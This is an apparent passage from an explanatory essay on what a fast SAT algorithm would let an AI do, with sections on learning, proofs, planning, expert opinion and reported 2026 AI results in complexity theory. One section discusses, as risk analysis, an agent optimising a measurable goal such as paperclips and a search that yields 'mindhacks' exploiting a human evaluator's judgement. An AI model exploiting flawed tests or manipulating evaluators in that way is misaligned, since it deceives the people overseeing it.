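Other work in 2026 has produced modest gains on code that experts had already optimised. *CAKE* (2026) describes AI agents that write kernels for language models. One kernel ran on average 1.33 times as fast as its baseline, and another became 1.14 times as fast as the agents' own first working version. Companies report larger gains elsewhere. According to daily.dev's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of Google DeepMind's May 2026 update, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to train a transformer twice as fast, and the software company Schrödinger trained models of the forces between atoms four times faster.

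A twofold speed-up halves the cost of training a given model. If a developer instead spent the saving on twice as much training computation, the excess loss would fall by only about 6%, according to the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted.

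## What could an AI do with a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems?

To use a practical SAT algorithm, an AI or a person would only have to write a program that checks a proposed answer. A computer would convert that program into a formula, as section one described, and the algorithm would find an answer that passes the check or show that no answer of the required size does.

In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), Impagliazzo called the world in which P = NP "Algorithmica". He expected that in this world "the capacity of computers will become that currently depicted in science fiction". Most codes would also break, because it is easy to check whether a key decrypts a message. But he deliberately ignored the algorithm's speed, which matters a great deal.

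### Learning from examples

Suppose someone has a large collection of emails, each marked as spam or not, and wants a rule that will also work on new emails. One approach is to look for the smallest circuit of logic gates that gives the right answer on every example. A computer can check a proposed circuit by running it on all the examples, so whether any circuit with at most 500 gates fits them is an NP question. An AI that could answer such questions quickly could find the smallest size with about nine of them, each halving the range of possible sizes.

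A circuit that fits past examples may only have memorised them. A commenter raised this worry in *What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?*, a LessWrong thread about a version of SAT with at most three variables in each clause. Another commenter replied that the smallest circuit that produced the first hundred or so Fibonacci numbers would compute each one by adding the previous two, rather than store them all.

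In 1987 Anselm Blumer and colleagues published a theorem that makes this idea precise. Let |H| be the number of rules the learner can choose from, and call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs.

1. A bad rule fits one random example with a probability below 1 − ε.
2. It fits m independent examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all m examples is below |H|e^(−εm).
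4. That probability is at most δ if

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With that many examples, the learner can pick any rule in H that fits them all. With probability at least 1 − δ, that rule will be right on at least a fraction 1 − ε of new inputs. Learning a small circuit takes fewer examples because there are fewer small circuits to choose from.

### A circuit with 500 gates

Engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates, which output false only when both inputs are true. Suppose the circuit has 500 of them and each example has 524 bits of input. Each input to a gate can then come from any of 1,024 places, and it takes 10 bits to name one. With two inputs per gate, the whole circuit takes 10,000 bits to describe, so |H| is at most 2^10,000 and ln|H| is about 6,931. If ε and δ are both 0.01, the learner needs

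m ≥ (6,931 + 4.6) / 0.01 ≈ 694,000 examples

That is about 69 examples per bit of the description. Cutting δ to one in a million would add only about 900 examples, but halving ε would double the total.

The formula has 10,000 variables for the wiring, plus a variable for the output of each gate on each example. With 500 gates and 694,000 examples, that makes about 3.5 × 10⁸ variables. The clauses require every gate to follow the NAND rule and the last gate to give the right answer. The table shows how long the SAT algorithm would take at 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the speed of a leading supercomputer, if it took exactly N², N³ or N⁴ steps, where N is the number of variables. The last column uses the number of clauses as N instead.

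| Steps needed | N = 3.5 × 10⁸ variables | N = 7 × 10¹¹ clauses |
|---|---|---|
| N² | 0.1 seconds | 6 days |
| N³ | 1.3 years | 11 billion years |
| N⁴ | 460 million years | 8 × 10²¹ years |

The clause count is high because a simple version of the formula needs about 2,000 clauses for each gate on each example, to cover every place an input could come from. A cleverer version would need fewer. The variable count leaves out helper variables that would roughly triple it. The table also assumes all the constants are 1 and the computer can hold the formula in memory.

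Even with these simplifications, an algorithm that takes N⁴ steps would be useless here, although it would prove that P = NP. A 500-gate circuit is also small. It can add two 32-bit numbers, which takes 288 NAND gates, but multiplying two 16-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes more than 2,000. A circuit with 5,000 gates would need about nine million examples and 4.5 × 10¹⁰ variables. On the more favourable count, the N² algorithm would take 34 minutes and the N³ algorithm 2.9 million years.

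The theorem also holds only if the examples contain no errors, new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and some circuit of the chosen size fits the examples. Impagliazzo expected that a computer could learn English grammar from enough correct and incorrect sentences, with no special knowledge of language, but noted that this assumes people parse sentences by some simple procedure. Language models have since learned to handle grammar without a fast SAT algorithm and without anyone finding the smallest circuit.

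Today's solvers can already learn very simple rules this way. *Machine learning by satisfiability solving* presents a toy program that learns the English "-ed" rule for regular past-tense verbs from data. It also notes that such solvers can take a long and unpredictable time on some problems. A practical SAT algorithm would remove that uncertainty.

### Finding proofs

Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols is also an NP problem. In a March 1956 letter, *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, Gödel asked how the number of steps needed to decide this grows with n. Urquhart writes in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that the letter contains what can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP.

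Gödel defined φ(n) as the number of steps that the best possible machine would need for the hardest statement, and noted that φ(n) must be at least proportional to n. If it were only proportional to n, or even to n², he thought the consequences would be "of the greatest significance". A machine could then do all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions except choosing the axioms. People would pick an n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the question.

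Gödel thought it entirely possible that φ(n) grows this slowly, because a machine would only have to reduce the number of steps from N, the number of candidates, to log N or (log N)². With an alphabet of 64 symbols, for example, there are about 10^1,806 possible texts of 1,000 symbols, but the base-2 logarithm of that number is only 6,000, and its square is 36 million. He noted that mathematicians already knew of reductions this large in other problems. He also asked how quickly a machine could test whether a number is prime, and in 2002 three Indian computer scientists found a polynomial-time method. Most experts now think he was too optimistic about proofs in general.

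P versus NP is one of seven Millennium Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Aaronson writes that someone with a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems could search for formal proofs that settle the other six, assuming the proofs exist and are not too long, say at most 10¹² symbols. Suppose, for illustration, that each symbol of the proof adds 100 variables to the formula. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, an algorithm that takes N² steps for N variables would find a proof of a million symbols in a hundredth of a second, but would need about 300 years to find one of 10¹² symbols.

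Some short statements have only very long proofs, and the 3-SAT thread gives a way to construct them. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, one can write a statement of some length n that means "this statement has no proof shorter than f(n) symbols." In a consistent system, the statement must be true, since a proof that short would prove something false. Any proof of it therefore has at least f(n) symbols, but one does exist, because a computer could in principle list every shorter text and confirm that none of them proves the statement.

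One commenter said that a proof of more than 10,000 pages would be of little use to people anyway. Another pointed out that a statement with no short proof from the standard axioms might have one from slightly stronger axioms. Choosing axioms is also part of mathematics, the part that Gödel excluded. A SAT algorithm can search for proofs from any axioms it is given, but a proof checker can't settle whether those axioms are worth accepting.

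### Designs and plans

The same method works for anything with a computable test. In Impagliazzo's Algorithmica, a computer could find the best possible chip layout once engineers had defined "best", so they would no longer need rules of thumb. Programmers would describe the properties an output should have instead of writing instructions for computing it, and the computer would find an output that has them.

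A fast algorithm would also make it much easier to find faults in software. An AI could use it to check whether any 1,000-bit input makes a program crash within a million steps. There are about 10³⁰¹ such inputs, too many to try, but checking any one of them takes a single run of the program. The algorithm would either return an input that causes such a crash or establish that none exists. That would help attackers trying to break into the program as much as programmers trying to fix it.

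The test has to be a program that runs quickly. A chemist could ask for a molecule that binds to a certain protein in a simulation, but finding out whether the molecule cures a disease requires a trial in patients, which no formula can include. Aaronson similarly argues that P = NP would automate only the kind of creativity whose results a program can quickly verify. To get new symphonies as good as Mozart's, someone would first need a program that recognises them. A fast algorithm for NP-complete problems might help there too, by finding a neural network that matches the judgements of hundreds of experts, but nobody can work out mathematically how good the network's own judgements would be.

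### Counting and probabilities

P = NP would also help with problems higher in the polynomial hierarchy, such as finding the smallest circuit that gives the same output as an existing one on every input. Impagliazzo describes a two-stage method. An engineer first uses the SAT algorithm to build a program that checks whether two circuits always agree, by searching for an input on which they differ. Because this program is fast, the engineer can then use the SAT algorithm again to search for a small circuit that passes the check.

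The second search takes many more steps than the first. If the SAT algorithm takes N² steps, the checking program also takes about N² steps, so the formula describing it has size about N². Solving that formula takes about (N²)², or N⁴, steps. A problem with three alternating clauses takes about N⁸. All three kinds of problem are in P, but only the first two would be practical. For N = 10,000, on a computer that does 10¹⁸ steps a second, the first is instant, the second takes a hundredth of a second and the third takes about three million years.

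The two-stage method also shows why it matters that the algorithm works on every formula. Impagliazzo compares Algorithmica with a world where NP problems are easy on average but hard in the worst case. In the second world, the checking program would work on most circuits, but it could fail on the smallest possible circuit, which the engineer is looking for, because that circuit is atypical.

If P = NP, an AI could also estimate probabilities. This depends on counting solutions, which is harder than finding one. In the early 1980s, Larry Stockmeyer showed that a computer could count solutions approximately if it could solve problems in the polynomial hierarchy. A later version needs only coin tosses and the ability to solve SAT problems. Each step adds a random condition to the formula: an even (or odd) number of variables from a random group must be true. A given solution has a 50% chance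 of meeting each condition, so each condition removes about half of the remaining solutions.

If a formula has about a million (2²⁰) solutions, about 1,000 will be left after ten conditions. After 30 conditions, the chance that any remain is below one in 1,000. The number of conditions needed to eliminate them all therefore gives a rough estimate of how many solutions there were. For a better estimate, one can join 100 copies of the formula, each with its own variables. If the original has M solutions, the combined formula has M¹⁰⁰, so a fourfold error in the combined formula's count becomes an error of only 1.4% in M.

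In 1986 Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed that approximate counting can also be used to pick solutions almost uniformly at random. Suppose the first variable is true in about 750 solutions and false in about 250. The computer sets it to true with probability three-quarters, then counts again to set the second variable, and continues until it has set them all.

Approximate counting would let a computer reason about causes it can't see. Suppose a program simulates a power station and uses random bits to decide which parts fail. An engineer sees a set of warning lights and wants to know how likely it is that a certain valve is stuck. The answer is the number of random inputs that produce both the lights and the stuck valve, divided by the number that produce the lights. If the lights have only a one in 10³⁰ chance of appearing in the simulation, random runs would almost never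 produce them, but approximate counting would still work. Impagliazzo compares such estimates to those of Mr. Spock in *Star Trek*.

The post that opened the 3-SAT thread also lists exact inference in Bayesian networks, models that link uncertain events by probabilities, among the problems a fast algorithm would solve. But exact inference requires an exact count of solutions, and nobody knows whether P = NP would make exact counting easy. The approximate answer would be good enough for most purposes.

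### Building an agent

A commenter in the 3-SAT thread proposed combining these abilities into an AI that learns and plans, using two kinds of question.

1. Given everything observed so far, what program of limited size and running time reproduces the observations to within a certain error?
2. Given that program as a model of the world, what sequence of actions will probably lead to a chosen outcome within a certain number of steps?

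The first is the learning problem again, with programs instead of circuits. The second isn't quite an NP question, because checking that a plan will "probably" work means counting possible futures. The AI could instead generate a fixed set of random futures from the model and ask for a plan that succeeds in all of them. The bound from Blumer and colleagues then applies to plans as well as to circuits. A plan that takes 200 bits to describe and succeeds in about 14,300 random futures would, with 99% confidence, fail in fewer than 1% of the futures the model can produce.

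Another commenter objected that a SAT algorithm can answer only precisely defined questions, and that nobody can precisely define intelligence. The first commenter replied that the agent's designer wouldn't need such a definition, only a test of the outcome, such as how many paperclips a factory has made. This is a good reply for goals that are easy to measure. The proposer accepted that building an AI that wanted what people want would be much harder, and thought the algorithm would make dangerous AI easier to build without helping much with safe AI.

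The thread also discusses a way to handle problems that nobody can define precisely. Researchers, assumed to have a working simulation of a human mind, would use the SAT algorithm to search for short phrases that the simulated person would judge to be insights. One participant worried that many of the phrases would be "mindhacks", which would affect the person's judgement without containing any insight. The proposer suggested limiting the length of the phrases, having a team review them, and showing the 100,000 best in random order. These precautions might help, but the worry applies to any test that only roughly captures what people want, because a search this powerful will find answers that exploit the test's mistakes, if any exist.

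The agent's model of the world has the same weakness. The learning theorem guarantees that the model will usually be right in situations like those it learned from, but a planner looks for actions that lead to different ones. A model that has learned from ordinary flights could be accurate for every ordinary manoeuvre but wrongly predict that a steep dive saves fuel, and a search for the most economical route may well then recommend one. The agent could test its plans, record where the model failed and learn a better model, but each test would take as long as the real events do.

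### Beating a particular opponent

In a discussion of fast SAT algorithms, a commenter pointed out that finding perfect moves in Go is probably outside NP, so even P = NP might not make it easy. Paul Christiano replied that a player only needs to beat the opponent it actually faces. If a computer can simulate that opponent, it can check whether a list of moves wins by playing them against the simulation, so finding a winning list is an NP problem. He acknowledged that the constant factors would be bad because the formula would have to encode the opponent.

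He is right if the opponent is a known program that always gives the same replies to the same moves. Suppose the program uses ten billion steps for each of its 60 moves, and each step adds one variable to the formula. The formula would then have 6 × 10¹¹ variables. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, an N² algorithm would find a winning list of moves, if one existed, in about four days, while an N³ algorithm would need about seven billion years.

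The argument gets weaker when the opponent is less predictable. If the opponent chooses between two replies by a coin toss on each of 60 moves, there are up to 2⁶⁰ possible games, and one list of moves won't win them all, so the player needs a strategy that can react. Finding the strategy with the best chance of winning against a random opponent is, in general, as hard as any problem in PSPACE. But a computer could look for a small program that wins most of a large sample of games, which is an NP problem. It could also look for a program that beats every slightly smaller one. That problem has two alternating quantifiers ("there is a program" and "for every smaller program"), so a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems would let the computer solve it in polynomial time too, though it would take longer.

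A human opponent is harder still, because nobody has a program of a person to put into the formula. The player would have to learn a model from the person's past games and then search for moves that beat the model, but the model could be wrong about how the person would respond to exactly those moves. So Christiano's reply shows that the theoretical difficulty of perfect play needn't stop anyone from winning, but much of the problem becomes predicting the opponent. He applied the same argument to plans in general, where the computer would have to simulate the relevant part of the world.

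### What would stay hard

Even if P = NP, the hardest problems in PSPACE might stay hard, and the hardest problems in EXP certainly would (see section one). Some planning problems are hard simply because the plan is too long. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, 64 discs take at least 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves. At a billion moves a second, that would take almost 600 years, even for someone who knew every move in advance.

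Uncomputable problems would stay uncomputable. One example, mentioned in the 3-SAT thread, is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data. With a practical SAT algorithm, a computer could search all programs up to a certain length and running time, but it would miss a short program that took longer than that to run.

The algorithm also can't supply missing data. It could find an experiment in which two rival theories predict different results, as long as each theory is a program that runs quickly, but someone would still have to do the experiment. Each experiment with a yes-or-no result provides at most one bit of information, so telling apart 2^1,000 rival theories could take 1,000 experiments even if the computer chose each one perfectly.

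In chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors grow quickly. A fast SAT algorithm could help find the starting conditions that best fit the readings from satellites and weather stations, which would improve forecasts somewhat. But many slightly different starting conditions would fit the readings equally well. If the differences between them doubled every two days, forecasting ten days further ahead with the same accuracy would require measurements 32 times more precise.

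## How likely is such an algorithm, and could an AI find it?

Everything in the previous section depends on an algorithm that most researchers think doesn't exist. The computer scientist William Gasarch has polled his colleagues about P versus NP three times, getting between 100 and about 150 responses each time.

| Year | Expect P ≠ NP | Expect P = NP | Other answers or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
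| 2002 | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| 2012 | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| 2019 | 88% | 12% | none |

The share who expect P = NP hardly changed, so the majority grew mainly because fewer people gave some other answer or none. In 2019, 99% of the respondents who had thought hard about the problem expected P ≠ NP. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages are only a rough guide to opinion in the field.

### Reasons for the majority view, and some dissent

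Gasarch gives his own reasons for doubting that SAT or any other NP-complete problem has a polynomial algorithm in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Lance Fortnow. Many people have looked for one, and all have failed. He is more persuaded by the fact that a polynomial algorithm for one NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP. People who schedule flights and people who design chips have worked on different NP-complete problems for different purposes, and a polynomial algorithm found by either group would have solved the other's problems too.

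Another reason to think P ≠ NP is the sharp line between easy and hard problems. If every clause of a formula has two variables, SAT is easy. In the clause (x or y), making x false forces y to be true, which may force the value of a third variable, and a computer can follow these chains quickly. With three variables in a clause, making one false still leaves a choice between the other two, and the problem becomes NP-complete. In *Our Thoughts on P=NP* (Lipton 2020), an account of an interview with Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan, Regan calls this line the deepest evidence for P ≠ NP. If P = NP, the line isn't real, and someone would have to explain why so many algorithms stop working exactly where it seems to be.

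Regan admits that some evidence points the other way. Most instances of NP-complete problems are easy, and SAT solvers do well in practice. Lipton wonders whether the field has guessed wrong, since mathematicians have settled many old conjectures only after someone tried to prove the opposite.

Donald Knuth, whose two SAT solvers appeared earlier, is the best-known dissenter. In a 2014 interview he said he expected P = NP. If M is a huge but finite number, so many possible algorithms take at most n^M steps that he found it hard to believe they all fail. But he thought any proof would almost surely be non-constructive, so it wouldn't supply the algorithm. M could be so large that nobody ever learns its value, and P = NP would then have no practical use.

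### A million-dollar bet

In the LessWrong discussion of fast SAT algorithms, Paul Christiano said he would bet his life against a dollar on P ≠ NP. Another commenter put the probability of P ≠ NP at about 97%, with 1% for a proof of P = NP and 2% for the possibility that the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle the question. Christiano then conceded that he had been overconfident. He said most of the risk came from the possibility that he and most other computer scientists had completely misunderstood the subject.

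He instead offered a bet in which he would pay $1 million if an algorithm provably solved 3-SAT in at most about n⁴ steps for n variables. If a proof of P ≠ NP won general acceptance, the other commenter would pay him $10,000 with a probability of one in a million, which is worth one cent on average. The other commenter wanted to replace n⁴ with n⁷, because some useful polynomial algorithms have large exponents, such as a test for prime numbers that takes about n⁶ steps.

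Christiano put the probability of losing at roughly one in a million. At that probability, his expected loss is $1 and his expected gain is at most a cent. Financially, the bet makes sense only if the probability of losing is below one in 100 million. He still found the bet attractive because he would probably stop caring about a million dollars if such an algorithm appeared.

His estimate is for a provable algorithm with a small exponent, not for P = NP itself, so someone who agreed with Knuth could accept the same bet.

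### Levin's universal search

Even a non-constructive proof of P = NP would show that we already have a polynomial-time algorithm, the universal search that Leonid Levin described in 1973. It tries every possible program and checks what each one produces.

1. In round k, the computer runs every program of up to k bits. A program of ℓ bits gets 2^(k−ℓ) steps.
2. The computer checks each program's output against the formula, and stops if the output is a satisfying assignment.
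3. If no program succeeds, the computer starts round k + 1, in which every program gets twice as many steps.

Suppose some program of ℓ bits would find the answer in t steps. There are 2^ℓ programs of that length, so by the time this one has had t steps, the others of the same length have had about 2^ℓ × t steps between them. Apart from smaller factors, that is also the cost of the whole search. If P = NP, one fixed program finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time. Its length doesn't depend on the formula, so 2^ℓ is a constant and the universal search takes polynomial time too. (If the formula has no satisfying assignment, this version of the search never stops.)

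The constant makes the search useless. Suppose the fast program is only 100 bits long, about as long as a 12-letter word, and runs in a millionth of a second. The universal search would need about 2¹⁰⁰ millionths of a second, or 40 quadrillion years.

A proof that P = NP would immediately show that Levin's search is a polynomial algorithm, but a practical algorithm might never follow. Nicky Mouha, a cryptographer quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), similarly says that if P = NP, almost all codes would be breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice.

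A practical algorithm might also solve every formula that anyone gives it, even if nobody could prove that it always will. It wouldn't have to run in polynomial time either. An algorithm that took 1.0001ⁿ steps for a formula with n variables could solve one with 300,000 variables in about three hours at a billion steps a second.

### Shortcuts from physics

P and NP describe ordinary computers, so perhaps some other physical process could solve NP-complete problems faster. Aaronson reviews the main proposals in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005). One is to dip two glass plates joined by pegs into soapy water. The soap film between the pegs tends to shrink, so it might settle into the shortest network that joins them, and finding that network is an NP-hard problem (at least as hard as the NP-complete ones). Aaronson tried this with a few pegs and found that the film sometimes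 settled into a longer network. Other proposals, such as travelling near the speed of light while a computer at home runs for a very long time, need an exponential amount of energy.

Quantum computers offer a real but limited gain. Lov Grover showed in 1996 that a quantum computer can find one right answer among N possibilities in about √N steps. It can hold all the possibilities at once, but reading its memory returns only one of them. Each possibility has an amplitude, a number whose square is the probability that reading the memory returns that possibility. All the amplitudes start at 1/√N. Each step of Grover's algorithm raises the right answer's amplitude, by roughly 2/√N at first and by less later, so it gets close to 1 after about 0.8 × √N steps.

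For a formula with 100 variables, this cuts about 10³⁰ trials to about 10¹⁵ steps. But the number of steps still grows exponentially, so the same number of steps handles only twice as many variables as trying every possibility would. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved that no quantum algorithm can do much better if it can only test possibilities. A much better one would have to use the structure of the formula, and nobody knows how to do that in polynomial time for every formula.

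### Why nobody has proved P ≠ NP

A proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every polynomial-time algorithm for NP-complete problems, however strange. Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026). A clique is a group of nodes in a network that are all linked to one another, and finding large cliques is NP-complete. Gasarch invented a silly algorithm for this problem, which doesn't work. It calculates numbers called eigenvalues from the network and checks whether two of them, in positions given by prime numbers, are far enough apart, without searching for a clique in any recognisable way.

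A commenter replied that Turing used a short proof to rule out every algorithm for the halting problem. His method, diagonalisation, uses a program that simulates other programs and then does the opposite of what they do. Theorists have tried to adapt it to the question of whether P equals NP, and three results explain why this and later methods have failed.

**Relativisation.** An oracle is an imaginary device that answers one kind of question in a single step. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found one oracle that makes P and NP equal for programs that can consult it, and another that makes them different. An oracle of the second kind might check guesses at a secret string of n bits. Checking a guess takes one question, but finding the string can take 2ⁿ. Diagonalisation works the same way whether or not programs have an oracle. If it could settle P versus NP by itself,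 the answer would be the same with both oracles, but the answers differ.

**Natural proofs.** Another approach is to show that SAT needs very large circuits. Proofs of this kind usually show that a function has a property that no function with a small circuit has. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that most random functions also have these properties, and that a computer can test for them fairly quickly from a table of the function's outputs. Such a test would break much of cryptography, which uses functions that have small circuits but look random. If strong cryptography of this kind is possible, no proof of this type can show that SAT needs circuits larger than polynomial size.

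**Algebrisation.** Around 1990 researchers found a method that avoids the oracle problem. They turned logical formulas into polynomials, for example by writing "x and y" as xy and "not x" as 1 − x, and gave the variables values other than 0 and 1. This led to several major theorems, but in 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that the method wasn't enough to settle P versus NP. They let programs consult a polynomial version of an oracle, and again found cases in which P and NP are equal and cases in which they differ.

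Many people have claimed to have settled whether P equals NP. Gerhard Woeginger's list had 116 such claims by 2016, of which Regan counted 62 for P = NP and 49 for P ≠ NP. When a journal published another claimed proof of P ≠ NP, Allender and Williams replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (2025) that it made an unjustified assumption about all possible SAT algorithms.

### AI results before October 2026

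The first AI contributions to the theory were small. In 2025 Ansh Nagda, Prabhakar Raghavan and Abhradeep Thakurta used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system, on a problem called MAX-4-CUT. The goal is to divide a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. They proved that guaranteeing more than 98.7% of the best possible number is NP-hard, lowering the threshold from 98.83%. AlphaEvolve found a gadget, a small network that translates one constraint of a known hard problem into a piece of the new one. AlphaEvolve is well suited to this sort of search because a computer can score a gadget automatically.

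In his June post, Fortnow argued that such progress wouldn't extend to P versus NP. He didn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, whether by people, machines or both together. AI had recently disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, but Fortnow saw "a huge chasm" between problems like that and the Millennium Problems. He also thought complexity theory was too messy for Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. He couldn't get an AI to produce even a trivial result about P in Lean.

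Both of those reasons looked much weaker by the end of November. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Problems, on 8 September. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude produced a proof of another Millennium Problem, the Riemann hypothesis. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that people in the Lean community have verified it. AI companies also released Lean proofs of several major claims in complexity theory.

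### The Unique Games Conjecture

The largest batch of results came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) singles out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

The conjecture is about systems of equations such as x − y = 3, in which arithmetic wraps around after some fixed prime number, as hours do on a clock. If every equation can be true at once, a solution is easy to find, because choosing any value for one variable determines all the others connected to it. But if 1% of the equations are wrong, using even one of them can make every value derived from it wrong. According to the conjecture, for a large enough prime, finding values that satisfy just 1% of the equations is NP-hard even when 99% of them can be true together.

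How well many problems can be approximated depends on whether the Unique Games Conjecture is true. One such problem is dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A 1995 algorithm guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

Experts used to disagree about whether the Unique Games Conjecture was true. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) describes how papers by Khot, Dor Minzer, Muli Safra and others got about halfway to a proof and persuaded one prominent doubter. OpenAI's proof comes with a Lean version. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, at first found the manuscript almost unreadable without AI help. *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that she then studied it with Khot, Minzer, Johan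 Håstad and others, and began lecturing on how it works. The title of her November talk still ended with "Proved (!!?)", but support for the proof now goes well beyond OpenAI's announcement.

The theorem shows that some approximation problems are as hard as NP-complete problems. If P = NP, both kinds of problem are easy, so the theorem doesn't make a practical SAT algorithm any less likely.

### Faster algorithms for 3-SAT and other problems

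AI systems also helped find algorithms that most experts had thought impossible. A day before OpenAI's release, Josh Alman and Virginia Williams posted faster algorithms for two standard problems, using a key idea from an Anthropic model. One problem is 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The best exponent in its running time had long been 2 and is now 1.9992. If the constant factors were equal, this would save about 1% of the work for a list of a million numbers. The other problem is finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, where the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995.

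Later that month, an OpenAI model refuted the exponential-time hypothesis (ETH), which says that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. The new method takes roughly

2^(C·n/√(log n))

steps, for some constant C. Anthropic released its own proof soon afterwards. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that two of the researchers behind the hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, agreed to examine OpenAI's proof with Ryan Williams, but said that their involvement shouldn't count as certification. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow says he hasn't checked the proof himself but considers the hypothesis dead. Other theorists have already posted simpler versions.

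SETH, the stronger hypothesis behind the claim that accurate attention needs quadratic time, implies ETH and so fails with it.

The algorithm is still far from practical. The square root of log n grows so slowly that the saving appears only in enormous formulas. The best earlier algorithms for 3-SAT take about 1.31ⁿ steps. If C were 10, the new one would be faster only above about 10²⁰⁰ variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), both original papers say that their algorithms aren't meant for actual use.

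The gain also doesn't carry over to every NP-complete problem. Translating the travelling-salesman problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the saving disappears. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) extends a similar saving to a general model of problems with checkable answers, but the saving is relative to the time needed for checking. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) argues that a weaker hypothesis is still plausible, namely that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.99) steps, or with any other fixed power of n below 1 in the exponent. A polynomial algorithm would have to be far faster than that.

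### Progress towards a proof of P ≠ NP

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. For a table of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have similar formulas with many more terms. A computer can calculate determinants quickly, but the best known methods for permanents take about 2ⁿ steps for an n × n table. VP ≠ VNP means that no circuit of polynomial size that uses only addition and multiplication can calculate permanents.

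Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that people have seen this problem as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Anthropic's bound, the stronger of the two, is 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c. If c were 1, a table with 1,000 rows would need at least about three million operations, while the best known methods take about 10³⁰¹. The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary programs, which can read the individual bits of a number. Anthropic's proof passed Lean's checks, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company's warning that no human mathematician had checked it.

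The next day's OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication may contain something closer to P versus NP. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed an intermediate claim in it, that an ordinary logic circuit needs at least n(log n)^a gates, for some positive a, to check a list of n items for duplicates. Earlier bounds for comparable problems grew only in proportion to n. Nobody has confirmed the new bound yet. Even if it is right, it is far below quadratic, and Fortnow had suggested proving that SAT has no quadratic algorithm as a much easier exercise than proving P ≠ NP.

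OpenAI's October release did not include a proof of P ≠ NP, "surely not for lack of trying", as Aaronson put it. The model had attempted about 4,000 open problems and solved roughly a tenth of them. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium prizes, still listed P versus NP as unsolved in early December, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*. But after the November results, Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports. Fortnow's prediction for his own lifetime now looks much less likely to hold than it did in June.

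### Could an AI find a practical SAT algorithm?

More capable AI makes it more likely that someone will settle P versus NP, but it can't change the answer. If P ≠ NP, no AI will find a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT, because none exists.

The events of October weaken the polls as evidence. Most experts believed the conjectures about 3SUM, shortest paths and 3-SAT, and all three failed within a month. Gasarch had drafted his post about two years earlier, and noted in it that the case for the first two was weaker than the case for P ≠ NP. Only about 15 to 20 problems were known to be equivalent to 3SUM, and a similar number to shortest paths, and neither was linked to a whole class like NP. He still believed both conjectures. After three such failures, it's hard to defend odds of a million to one against P = NP, though a provable n⁴ algorithm for 3-SAT remains far less likely than P = NP.

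Unlike an AI looking for a proof, an AI looking for a practical algorithm could test each candidate program on millions of formulas and keep the fastest. But this would select for programs that exploit patterns in those formulas, as today's solvers do. A program that passed every test could still take exponential time on a formula that encodes a new problem, such as factoring a large number.

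## Would one breakthrough lead to further ones?

If someone found a practical SAT algorithm after all, it would make many tasks much easier, perhaps including the search for the next breakthrough. Commenters argued about this in 2010 under *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*. They used "foom" to mean an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement to an AI makes the next one come sooner.

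### The argument between JoshuaZ and Christiano

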